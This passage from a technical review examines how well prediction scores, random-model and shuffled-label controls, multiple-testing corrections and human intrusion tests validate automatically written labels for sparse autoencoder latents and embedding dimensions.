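O'Neill, Ye and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on text embeddings in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. For each field they trained SAEs of several sizes and concentrated on three, which ranged from 3,072 latents, with 16 active per abstract, to 9,216 latents, with 64 active.

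GPT-4o wrote each latent's label after reading the five abstracts with the highest values and some random inactive ones. The researchers told it to apply Occam's razor by choosing the simplest concept that fitted the evidence, and found that this improved the scores considerably. GPT-4o-mini then read the label with a single abstract, reasoned step by step, and gave a number from −1 (certain that the latent is inactive) to 1 (certain that it is active). It did this for three active and three inactive abstracts per latent. The researchers had wanted five of each but used three to save money.

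The main score was the correlation between these six confidence ratings and the truth, coded as 1 or −1. Across the SAEs, the median ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and from 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. Smaller SAEs scored higher, and the researchers think this is because their latents represent coarser concepts, which are easier to name. If so, an analyst can't use the score to choose between SAEs of different sizes, because coarse latents will score higher than specific ones.

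O'Neill and colleagues also tried different pairs of models for labeling and scoring 50 astrophysics latents. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, labels by GPT-4o did about as well as labels by GPT-3.5. They took this as a sign that predicting activations is harder than writing labels. It could equally mean that a weak scorer's predictions are too inaccurate to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

A label may score well even if it misses what the latent responds to. A latent labelled "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" had a correlation above 0.99. Gibbs sampling is a way of drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution, and the top abstract was about a form of it. But the second was about the generalisation error of the "Gibbs algorithm", and the third was about pruning neural networks with "Gibbs distributions". These are related but different things, so the latent may respond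 to the name Gibbs. Three random machine-learning abstracts will seldom mention Gibbs, so the label "anything named after Gibbs" would probably have scored just as well. The researchers suspected a similar effect elsewhere in their results, where latents for luminous blue variables, Lyman break galaxies and Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models appeared together. These topics have little in common except their similar acronyms, LBV, LBG and LTB.

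Two later studies of embeddings rely on other checks. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini read the ten sentences with the highest values and mark the latent as unlabelable if they have no clear common theme, but it doesn't test the labels on new sentences. Jiang and colleagues judged their new labels partly by whether search improved. A prediction test can also be done with less computation. A language model estimates what percentage of the active texts and what percentage of the inactive texts fit the label, and the score is the difference. Uninformative labels such as "factual English sentences" score low because they fit both groups.

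### How many test texts are enough

If a label is meaningless and the scorer is in effect tossing a coin for each text, it will get all six texts right with probability $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64. If all 9,216 latents in O'Neill and colleagues' largest SAE were meaningless, about 144 would have perfect scores. For some later analyses, the researchers kept only latents whose F1 and correlation were both at least 0.8. One mistake in six still gives an F1 of at least 0.8, so coin tosses would meet the F1 threshold 7 times in 64, or for about 1,000 latents. The correlation threshold is stricter, because a single fully confident mistake lowers the correlation to 0.71.

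Luck of this kind can't explain the medians, however, because coin tosses would give a median correlation of about zero. The labels as a group clearly contain information about the latents. But six texts are too few to judge an individual label, and someone using the SAE to search or sort papers will rely on individual labels. If a label lets the scorer judge 85% of texts correctly, the scorer will get all six right only 38% of the time ($0.85^6$), so a perfect score does little to distinguish that label from a better one, and an imperfect score doesn't show that the label is bad.

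The reliability of a perfect score also depends on how many latents are meaningless. If half of the 9,216 latents are meaningless and the labels for the rest are 95% accurate, about 3,390 labels for meaningful latents and 72 for meaningless ones will be correct on all six texts, so only 2% of the perfect scores are due to luck. If 95% of the latents are meaningless, more than a quarter of the perfect scores are due to luck.

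More texts help, but slowly. If a label gets 85 of 100 test texts right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 times that, or 7 percentage points, either way. The label's true accuracy on such texts could be anywhere from 78% to 92%. With the 200 texts per latent in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the margin is about 5 points. To halve the 7 points, the analyst needs 400 texts.

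*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs of language models, uses only 14 texts per latent for its version of detection. Two are the texts with the highest values, two come from a draw that favours high values, and ten come at random from the rest. With so few texts, a score of 85% for one latent has a margin of error of about 19 points. Also, if all ten random texts are inactive, a scorer that ignores the label and always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. The score for one label therefore means very little, but an average over thousands of latents can still show that one SAE does better than another, which is the benchmark's purpose.

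### Why a rare dimension needs a stricter test

Detection tests usually have equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but in a real collection nearly all texts are inactive. Suppose a dimension is active in 1% of texts, and its label catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.95}{2} = 0.925$$

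which looks excellent. Now apply the label to 10,000 texts.

| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Inactive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 texts that fit the label, 90 activate the dimension. Someone who expects a text to activate the dimension because it fits the label will therefore be right about 15% of the time, which is the label's precision.

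The problem is worse for most latents. Paulo and colleagues report that most of their latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data. At that rate, the same label would have a precision of under 2%.

Even a label that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive texts can have low precision. A label that wrongly flags 1% of inactive texts has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them ($0.99^{100}$). If the dimension is active in 1% of texts and the label again catches 90% of those, its precision is only 48%.

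The analyst can measure precision directly without a much larger test, because she already has the dimension's value for every text in the collection. She can search for texts that fit the label, for instance with the embedding method, have the scorer confirm the matches, and count how many of them activate the dimension. The result holds at least for the texts that the search finds. The balanced test is still useful for measuring how many active texts the label covers.

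### Different labels with similar scores

Prediction scores distinguish labels that differ enough. For one latent in Gemma 2, Paulo and colleagues compared a label from the top examples, about buffers that separate or protect things, with a label from the whole activation range, which added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first label scored 0.74 on detection and the second 0.93. For another latent, the top examples gave the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range gave a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54. An analyst unsure how to sample the examples can therefore write a label each way and keep the one that predicts better. She then needs to score that label on fresh texts, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

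The scores are worse at distinguishing labels that are close in meaning. O'Neill and colleagues took a family of eight astrophysics latents concerned with machine learning and replaced each label with that of the most similar latent from the machine-learning SAE. The correlation fell by only 0.07 on average. Some labels barely changed, such as "Gaussian Processes", which became "Gaussian Processes in Machine Learning". But the correlation fell by only 0.17 even when "Deep learning" was replaced with "CNNs and Applications", which names just one type of deep network. With six abstracts per latent, a difference of that size is also hard to distinguish from noise.

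*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a language-model latent that was active on phrases such as "said in a statement" and "said in an email". Its label was "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Most English sentences contain prepositional phrases, so taken literally the label fits nearly any text, yet it scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Presumably the scorer used only the "speech attribution" part. The test used up to 64 active and 64 inactive texts. All the active texts came from the upper half of the activation range, so the test wouldn't have detected a label that failed on the lower half.

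Harder inactive texts expose this kind of vagueness. When EleutherAI used texts that activated a latent's ten nearest neighbours, balanced accuracy on the detection test fell from over 80% to roughly chance. Texts that activated both latents probably account for some of the fall, but accuracy rose again as the neighbours became more distant, as one would expect if the labels named little more than the right general area.

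A small experiment from 2026 shows how uninformative the scores can become. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three sets of labels for 40 latents of Gemma 3 27B. For one set, it read the five texts with the highest values. For the other two, it read descriptions of Gemma's activations on those texts, written by a verbalizer (a language model trained to put a vector into words). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each label on ten active texts, ranked sixth to fifteenth by the latent's value, and ten inactive texts taken from other latents.

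All three sets scored close to chance on both detection and fuzzing. In an embedding test, the active texts were closer to the label than the inactive ones by only 0.01 to 0.02 in cosine similarity, and for about 40% of the labels the inactive texts were closer. Yet the labels often differed a lot between sets. For one latent, the label from example texts was about tokens in the name Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods, while a label from the verbalizer's descriptions was about product listings and selling guides. The three highest-activating texts mentioned Redbubble, but the fourth seemed to come from a shop selling honey, the seventh was a note about software fixes, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

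Both labels failed because the latent's lower-ranked texts had little to do with its top ones. Their tie isn't evidence that the labelling methods are equally good, because a test that every label fails can't rank them. The experiment also can't rule out modest differences between the methods. Each of the three sets had 40 labels with 20 texts per label, or 800 judgements, so a gap of less than about 5 points between two sets could be chance even if the judgements were all independent. A weak scorer is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the scorer was a much newer model than the Llama 3.1 with which Paulo and colleagues got a median of around 0.75. The scores are probably lower because of the labels, since five top texts are a poor sample of what a latent responds to, and perhaps also because of the latents.

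An analyst can't tell from a low score alone which of those two is at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent in a language model that distinguished Italian concepts from others. Its value was higher for a randomly chosen Italian item than for a randomly chosen other item 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o had labelled the latent "names of researchers and scientific authors". An analyst who tested that label on texts about Italy would find that it predicted badly, and might discard the latent as meaningless even though it had a simple meaning that GPT-4o had missed.

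### Correlated properties and function

A high score is also ambiguous, because a wrong label can score almost as well as the correct one. If 90% of latent 4071's 400 active texts contain an apology, as do 1% of the 99,600 inactive ones, the label "Apologies to passengers" has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. The correct label, "Delayed or cancelled journeys", might score 95% with a scorer that makes occasional mistakes. A test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts won't distinguish the two labels.

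Testing on the full collection will show that the label is wrong, because the collection contains 996 inactive texts with apologies and only 360 active ones, which gives the wrong label a precision of 27%. But the test works only because some travel companies apologise for things other than delays. If every apology in the corpus concerned a delay, the two properties would differ only on delays without an apology, and a scorer's ordinary mistakes could hide a difference that small. If the two properties always occurred together, testing on that corpus could not show which one the latent responds to. A high prediction score is therefore good evidence that the label tracks the dimension's values on texts like the test texts, but much weaker evidence that it names the property responsible.

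The score also does not test claims about the dimension's effects. For language models, Paulo and colleagues measure effects with a separate intervention score, which requires changing the latent and comparing the model's text with and without the change.

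## Control experiments with random models and deliberately spoiled labels

Random guessing may be too weak a baseline for a detection test. A label that scores 0.75 beats the 0.5 expected from guessing, but if the same procedure also gives 0.75 to labels for meaningless dimensions, or to labels taken from other dimensions, the score is no evidence that the label is true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis reported places in the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations. Some places matched by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for their number.

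The paper argues that research on neural networks has a similar weakness. A description of part of a network is an estimate from a finite sample, so it needs a null hypothesis, a specific alternative in which there is nothing to find. Such alternatives are easy to build, for instance by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and repeating the analysis, and each control tests something different.

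| Control | What it means if the score stays as high |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The score doesn't depend on anything the model learned |
| Random directions in a trained model | The chosen axes are no easier to label than arbitrary ones |
| Labels shuffled among dimensions | The labels fit other dimensions as well as their own |
| Labels spoiled by a known amount | The score can't detect that kind of error |

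### Labels for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control with random weights on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token vectors, which represent each token when the model starts processing it.

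| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Randomised except for token vectors | Trained | Random |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers at every occurrence | Trained |

In the noise control, a word such as "ferry" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so an SAE has nothing consistent to find. The two randomised versions have new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

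Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. The main score came from fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. Heap and colleagues reported it as an AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

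For the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results followed a similar pattern. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores differed between trained and random models, since their models had only one layer. In checks on some of the smaller models, using ten times as much training data or SAEs of other sizes changed the pattern little.

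The comparison could miss a small difference. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, the averages for two sets of 100 latents can differ by about 0.04 by chance. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that rarity tends to go with meaning in language, as with the word "serendipitous", but that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

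### What a random model's latents respond to

The random models' latents had similar scores but were simpler. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on each distinct token across its top examples. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 when a single token accounts for everything, and 3 when eight tokens have equal shares. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show the same growth in complexity. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and a high score, whose labels fitted activity across many different words. An average score hides this difference, because a latent for one word and a latent for an idea can both score 0.9.

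Random networks can have such latents because the text they process already has structure. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ says which few features are active, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same few features are still active but in new directions, where an SAE may find them again. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve the structure and may even strengthen it, but did not determine which effect explains their main result.

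They also acknowledge that an SAE may "faithfully interpret" the simple computation that a random network performs. If a latent responds to the word "small", the label "the word small" is true whether or not the model is trained. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a high score reveals something the model has learned than against the claim that the label is true of its latent.

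However, several of the labels that Heap and colleagues publish are wrong. In one of the randomised models, a latent was active on "small", and its label began "Adjectives describing size". But the latent was not active on "large" in the phrase "large dogs", which appears in one of its own top examples. Another latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". In both cases, the explainer described a concept when the latent was responding to a single word. Fuzzing can give such a label a high score, because "small" is an adjective of size and the tokens marked in the incorrect examples seldom are.

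An analyst can check for this by scoring a simple word rule alongside the label. If the presence of "delayed" or "cancelled" predicts latent 4071 as well as the label does, the label's score is not yet evidence that the latent responds to anything beyond those words.

### Random directions in a trained model

Another control keeps the trained model and randomises only the directions that receive labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B while holding some SAE components at or near random values. GPT-4o-mini then labelled 200 latents from each SAE. The score was the accuracy of its predictions on 50 active and 50 inactive texts per latent.

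In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The mean score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't proof that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But these directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of exactly 0.8 to its starting point $r$ has the form

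$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, so the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that has nothing to do with $r$. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space of that size the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Also, the encoder could learn freely. Since the encoder decides when a latent is active, and the label describes only when it is active, this version leaves the thing being labelled almost untouched.

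The better control for labels is the version with a random encoder, in which only the thresholds and the decoder were trained. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so an analyst who kept every label above that score would keep about 30% of the labels for random directions. Some of those labels may be true, since a random direction in a trained model can happen to match a real concept. But the score would give no reason to prefer the SAE's directions to arbitrary ones.

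Random directions can get high scores just by being active too often. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, tested SAE latents, neurons and random directions on passages written to fit their labels. It then scored each one on passages written for a different label, where a good dimension should score close to zero. SAE latents scored 2–4%, but neurons and random directions scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be impressive for a latent but nearly worthless for a neuron. *SAE-Audit* relies instead on AUROC, which depends on how the values rank, not on whether they are above zero. AUROC also makes sense for raw embedding coordinates, which are non-zero on nearly every text.

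A random control also has to resemble what it replaces. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 latents. The SAE had a separate threshold for each latent, while the random encoder had a single threshold that brought the mean numbers of active latents close together (122.6 and 127.8). But the random encoder's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the calibration sample. Such a mismatch may partly explain a random control's poor score.

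A random rotation is a simpler control for raw embedding coordinates, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among its null models that take little compute. The analyst multiplies every embedding by the same random rotation matrix, which leaves all dot products unchanged, then labels and scores the new coordinates the same way as the old ones. If the new coordinates get equally good labels, the original axes had no special meaning. This control is useless for an SAE trained from scratch on the rotated vectors, because the SAE can learn an encoder and decoder rotated to match, which produce the same latents.

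### The missing control for text embeddings

Nobody appears to have published a random-model control for the labelled dimensions of a text-embedding model. The closest evidence comes from BERT, an older language model whose token vectors researchers can average into a simple sentence embedding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a randomly initialised BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. It took the principal components of the averaged vectors at each layer and checked whether each one correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05. An analyst who saw only those components could have labelled them "positive reviews", although the model was untrained. According to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear after a correction for the number of tests.

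A correction doesn't remove the problem in the paper's larger experiment, which trained a simple classifier to read sentiment from the averaged token vectors of 1,000 sentences, using the ordinary BERT and 100 randomised copies. The classifier did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. The trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, but the test couldn't distinguish them at any layer. This is probably because an average of random token vectors still reflects which words a sentence contains, and words such as "wonderful" reveal a good deal about sentiment.

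*Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) randomised the properties assigned to concepts instead of the model. It predicted each concept's properties from BERT vectors, then replaced them with an equal number of randomly chosen properties. The vectors predicted these random properties significantly better than they predicted a table filled entirely with random numbers. The higher score came from the structure of the property table, in which each concept has only a few of the possible properties, so it was not evidence that BERT contained information about the random properties.

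These experiments don't use labels written by a language model, so they don't show what score such labels would get on an untrained embedding model. Many would probably do well. Even with random weights, two texts that share many words will tend to have similar averaged vectors, so an SAE could find latents for texts that mention ferries or Gibbs. An untrained model might also produce latents like the astrophysics ones that seemed to group topics by similar acronyms. A straightforward control would be to randomise the embedding model's weights, embed the same texts, train an SAE of the same size and use the same explainer and scorer. The resulting score would make O'Neill and colleagues' median correlations of up to 0.98 much easier to interpret.

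### Spoiling a correct label

The controls above rely on the assumption that a worse label gets a lower score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks this assumption with corruption tests, which start from a record of which inputs fit a neuron's correct concept.

The missing-labels test removes each mark with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random inputs until the total roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A metric detects the damage if its score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes if it detects the damage for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and in simulations.

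Suppose a dimension is active on exactly the 100 texts, out of 10,000, that fit its label. If half the marks disappear, the label is wrong about 50 texts, so its accuracy falls only from 1.00 to 0.995. But its recall is now 0.5 and its precision is still 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

| Score | Correct label | Half the marks missing | Twice as many marks |
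|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes because 9,900 texts neither fit the label nor activate the dimension, and the label's predictions remain correct for nearly all of them. In this example, the fall is just large enough to count as detected. If only 10 texts fitted the label, losing half the marks would lower accuracy by 0.0005, which is too little to be detected. Most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues studied are at least that rare.

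Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

The scores that studies of labels use most are among those that failed. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts measures balanced accuracy, which revealed the extra marks for only 54% of real neurons. AUROC, the score in Heap and colleagues' experiment, revealed them for 59%. Random and trained models may therefore have scored alike partly because AUROC barely penalises broad labels such as "Adjectives describing size".

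Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation detected the extra marks for over 99% of neurons when calculated on all the inputs, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the inputs with the highest values. OpenAI's original scores used a sample of this kind. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives this as the reason Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels that had scored very well on OpenAI's test.

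F1 calculated on a balanced sample also hides errors. In the example with twice as many marks, F1 would be about 0.995 on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, although its true value is 0.67. The analyst has to calculate F1 on the whole collection, or weight the sample so that active texts have their real frequency.

The results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced concepts with real broader categories, much as one might replace "dog" with "animal", instead of damaging the labels at random. Random damage alone might not be a fair test, because real labels don't go wrong at random. The researchers treat passing as necessary but not sufficient.

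### Shuffling labels among dimensions

A label might also score well because it would fit almost any dimension. To check, the analyst can score each label again on a dimension it wasn't written for. In the invented scores below, each row shows how well one label separates texts that activate a dimension from texts that don't, for each of four dimensions.

| Label | Latent 4071 | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
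|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or cancelled journeys | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Complaints about airlines | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hotel prices | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Skiing | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The original pairing, on the diagonal, has an average score of 0.90. The average across all 24 ways to pair the four labels with the four latents is 0.64. No other pairing reaches 0.90, so a pairing chosen at random would have a 1 in 24 chance, or about 0.04, of scoring this well.

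With more latents there are too many pairings to try them all, so the analyst draws $B$ of them at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for the p-value, where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real score and $T_b$ is the score in the $b$th random draw:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 prevents a p-value of zero. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 19 shuffles are enough to reach 0.05. The scorer needs to judge each text against each label only once. Every shuffle uses the same table of scores, so another shuffle takes almost no extra computation.

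This tests the labels as a group. To test latent 4071's label alone, the analyst scores the labels of 99 other latents on latent 4071's texts. If three of them score at least as high as latent 4071's own label, the p-value is $4/100 = 0.04$. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, scoring 99 extra labels for each of 9,216 latents would cost about $5,400 with detection or about $460 with embedding scoring.

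Both tests are fairly easy to pass, since a label that is only roughly right will still score higher than an unrelated one such as "Skiing". On latent 4071, for example, "Apologies to passengers" would score higher than nearly all the other labels. A harder version shuffles labels only among latents that respond to similar texts. In the table above, swapping the label for delays with the label for complaints lowers the average only to 0.80.

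Labels often fail to distinguish similar latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a large public collection of labels that human experts had written for language-model latents, and found that 82.1% of the latents shared a description with at least one other. If one latent responds to late trains and another to cancelled flights, both might be labelled "travel disruption". Each label may score well, and swapping them changes nothing. The paper proves that a score calculated for one latent at a time can't detect this, and proposes scoring labels by how well they tell latents apart. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise class successful prediction on new texts as moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they require the label to also survive difficult counterexamples and distinguish the latent from similar ones.

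Even then, several labels may fit a latent equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a deeper problem than a label fitting by luck, because a test against a null hypothesis can't distinguish between explanations that all pass. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For latent 4071, this would mean reporting both "apologies to passengers" and "delayed or cancelled journeys" until someone finds a text that fits only one of them.

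### Correcting for thousands of labels

If an analyst tests 9,216 meaningless labels and accepts every label with a p-value up to 0.05, she will accept about 461 of them. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues point out that when someone searches tens of thousands of latents for one that matches a given concept, some will match by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 9,216 labels, each label needs a p-value below about 0.000005. This makes even one false acceptance unlikely, but it rejects many good labels. A shuffling test would also need more than 184,000 draws per label to produce a p-value that small.

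The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false acceptances among the accepted labels. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share she will tolerate. She then accepts the labels ranked 1 to $k$. The table shows an example with ten labels and $q = 0.05$. The three labels it leaves out have p-values of 0.20 or more.

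| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Without a correction, seven labels pass. Bonferroni accepts the two with p-values below 0.005, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first five. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee on the false discovery rate holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. A false acceptance means accepting a label that does no better than the null hypothesis predicts, so a label that names a correlated property can still pass.

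The correction also shows whether a test uses enough texts. With the six abstracts per latent that O'Neill and colleagues used, a perfect score has a p-value of 1/64 under random guessing. At $q = 0.05$, perfect scores among 9,216 labels pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction only if there are at least 2,880 of them. With 20 texts, a label that gets 18 right has a p-value of about 0.0002, and it passes if at least 38 labels score 18 or higher.

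## What human judges can and cannot confirm

Most of the scores so far come from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as judges only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's. But human judges can confirm only what their task tests, and the most common tasks don't test whether a label is true.

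### Finding the outsider

The word intrusion test comes from research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) showed judges a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked them to find the intruder. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder.

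In one low-scoring topic, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the outsider, although the model had put it in the topic. Chang and colleagues also found that the type of topic model that usually predicted new documents best scored worst with the judges.

To test an embedding dimension, researchers usually show people four words that score high on it and one outsider, so someone guessing would find the outsider 20% of the time. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, gave five people one such question for each of the 300 dimensions of GloVe, a standard word embedding. On average, the participants found the outsider 28% of the time. They found it 71% of the time for a second embedding, whose training had pushed each dimension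 towards a chosen group of words from a thesaurus. The researchers mixed the two sets of questions so that the participants could not tell which embedding a question came from.

The judges in these studies never see a label, so a correct answer shows that the examples belong together but not why. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) reports a dimension with high values for the surnames of people called David, such as Copperfield, Beckham, Letterman and Petraeus. If the outsider were "soup", a judge could find it by noticing that the other words are surnames. The test would therefore not reveal that the label "surnames of famous people" is too broad.

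### Original dimensions against independent components

Musil and Mareček used the test to compare different axes for the same embeddings. They trained 512-dimensional vectors with word2vec, another standard method, on text that was mostly news and parliamentary proceedings. They used independent component analysis to find 512 new axes. Each axis has a positive and a negative end, which gives 1,024 questions. For each question, three judges saw the four most extreme words at one end and an outsider from the top tenth of another axis. The table shows how many outsiders each judge found.

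| Judge | Original dimensions | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317.3 (31%) | not tested | 425.6 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 291.5 (28%) | 273.7 (27%) | 467.1 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

The GPT-4 row has no percentages because Musil and Mareček say only that they tested it on a limited number of examples.

The scores for independent components look low partly because most of these axes seem to have a meaning at only one end. Suppose judges always find the outsider at a meaningful end and guess at the others. If $s$ is the share of ends with a meaning, then

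$$s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.416$$

which gives $s \approx 0.27$, or about 276 ends. That is just over half of the 512 components if each has one meaningful end. The same calculation gives about 141 meaningful ends for the original dimensions.

All three people found the outsider at 190 ends of the independent components but only 90 ends of the original dimensions. All three chose the same wrong word at 120 ends of the original dimensions, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. So people often saw the same pattern in a set of words, but not the pattern the dimension had produced.

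GPT-3.5 took a different test, so its scores can't be compared directly with people's. It tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times with the words in different places and required at least three correct answers. Five independent guesses would meet that standard only 6% of the time. The comparison between kinds of axes is still fair, and the results from people and both models indicate that the independent components are easier to interpret.

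### Language models in place of people

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to short texts. The judge sees five texts with some tokens marked in each, and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate a given SAE latent. The researchers served as the human judges for 56 latents of a small language model and chose correctly 65% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the texts came from the top of the activation range.

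Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the latents had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, compared with 0.64 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models' scores correlated even more closely with one another, at 0.85 to 0.91. These models may share habits that people lack, but the human scores were also less precise because a person answered 10 to 20 questions per latent, while a model answered 100. For a latent with a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points with 15 questions and 5 points with 100.

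*C²R* (2026) compared three people with GPT-5-mini on the prediction test, using 30 latents of Gemma 2 2B. Each person made 450 predictions about whether a latent was active. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. The correlation is more informative, because the match rate can be high just because latents are inactive on most texts. However, it is imprecise, with about 15 predictions per latent.

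Both studies concern activations inside language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model was better than people at labeling features of image models and predicting their values, but its direct comparison covers only two features.

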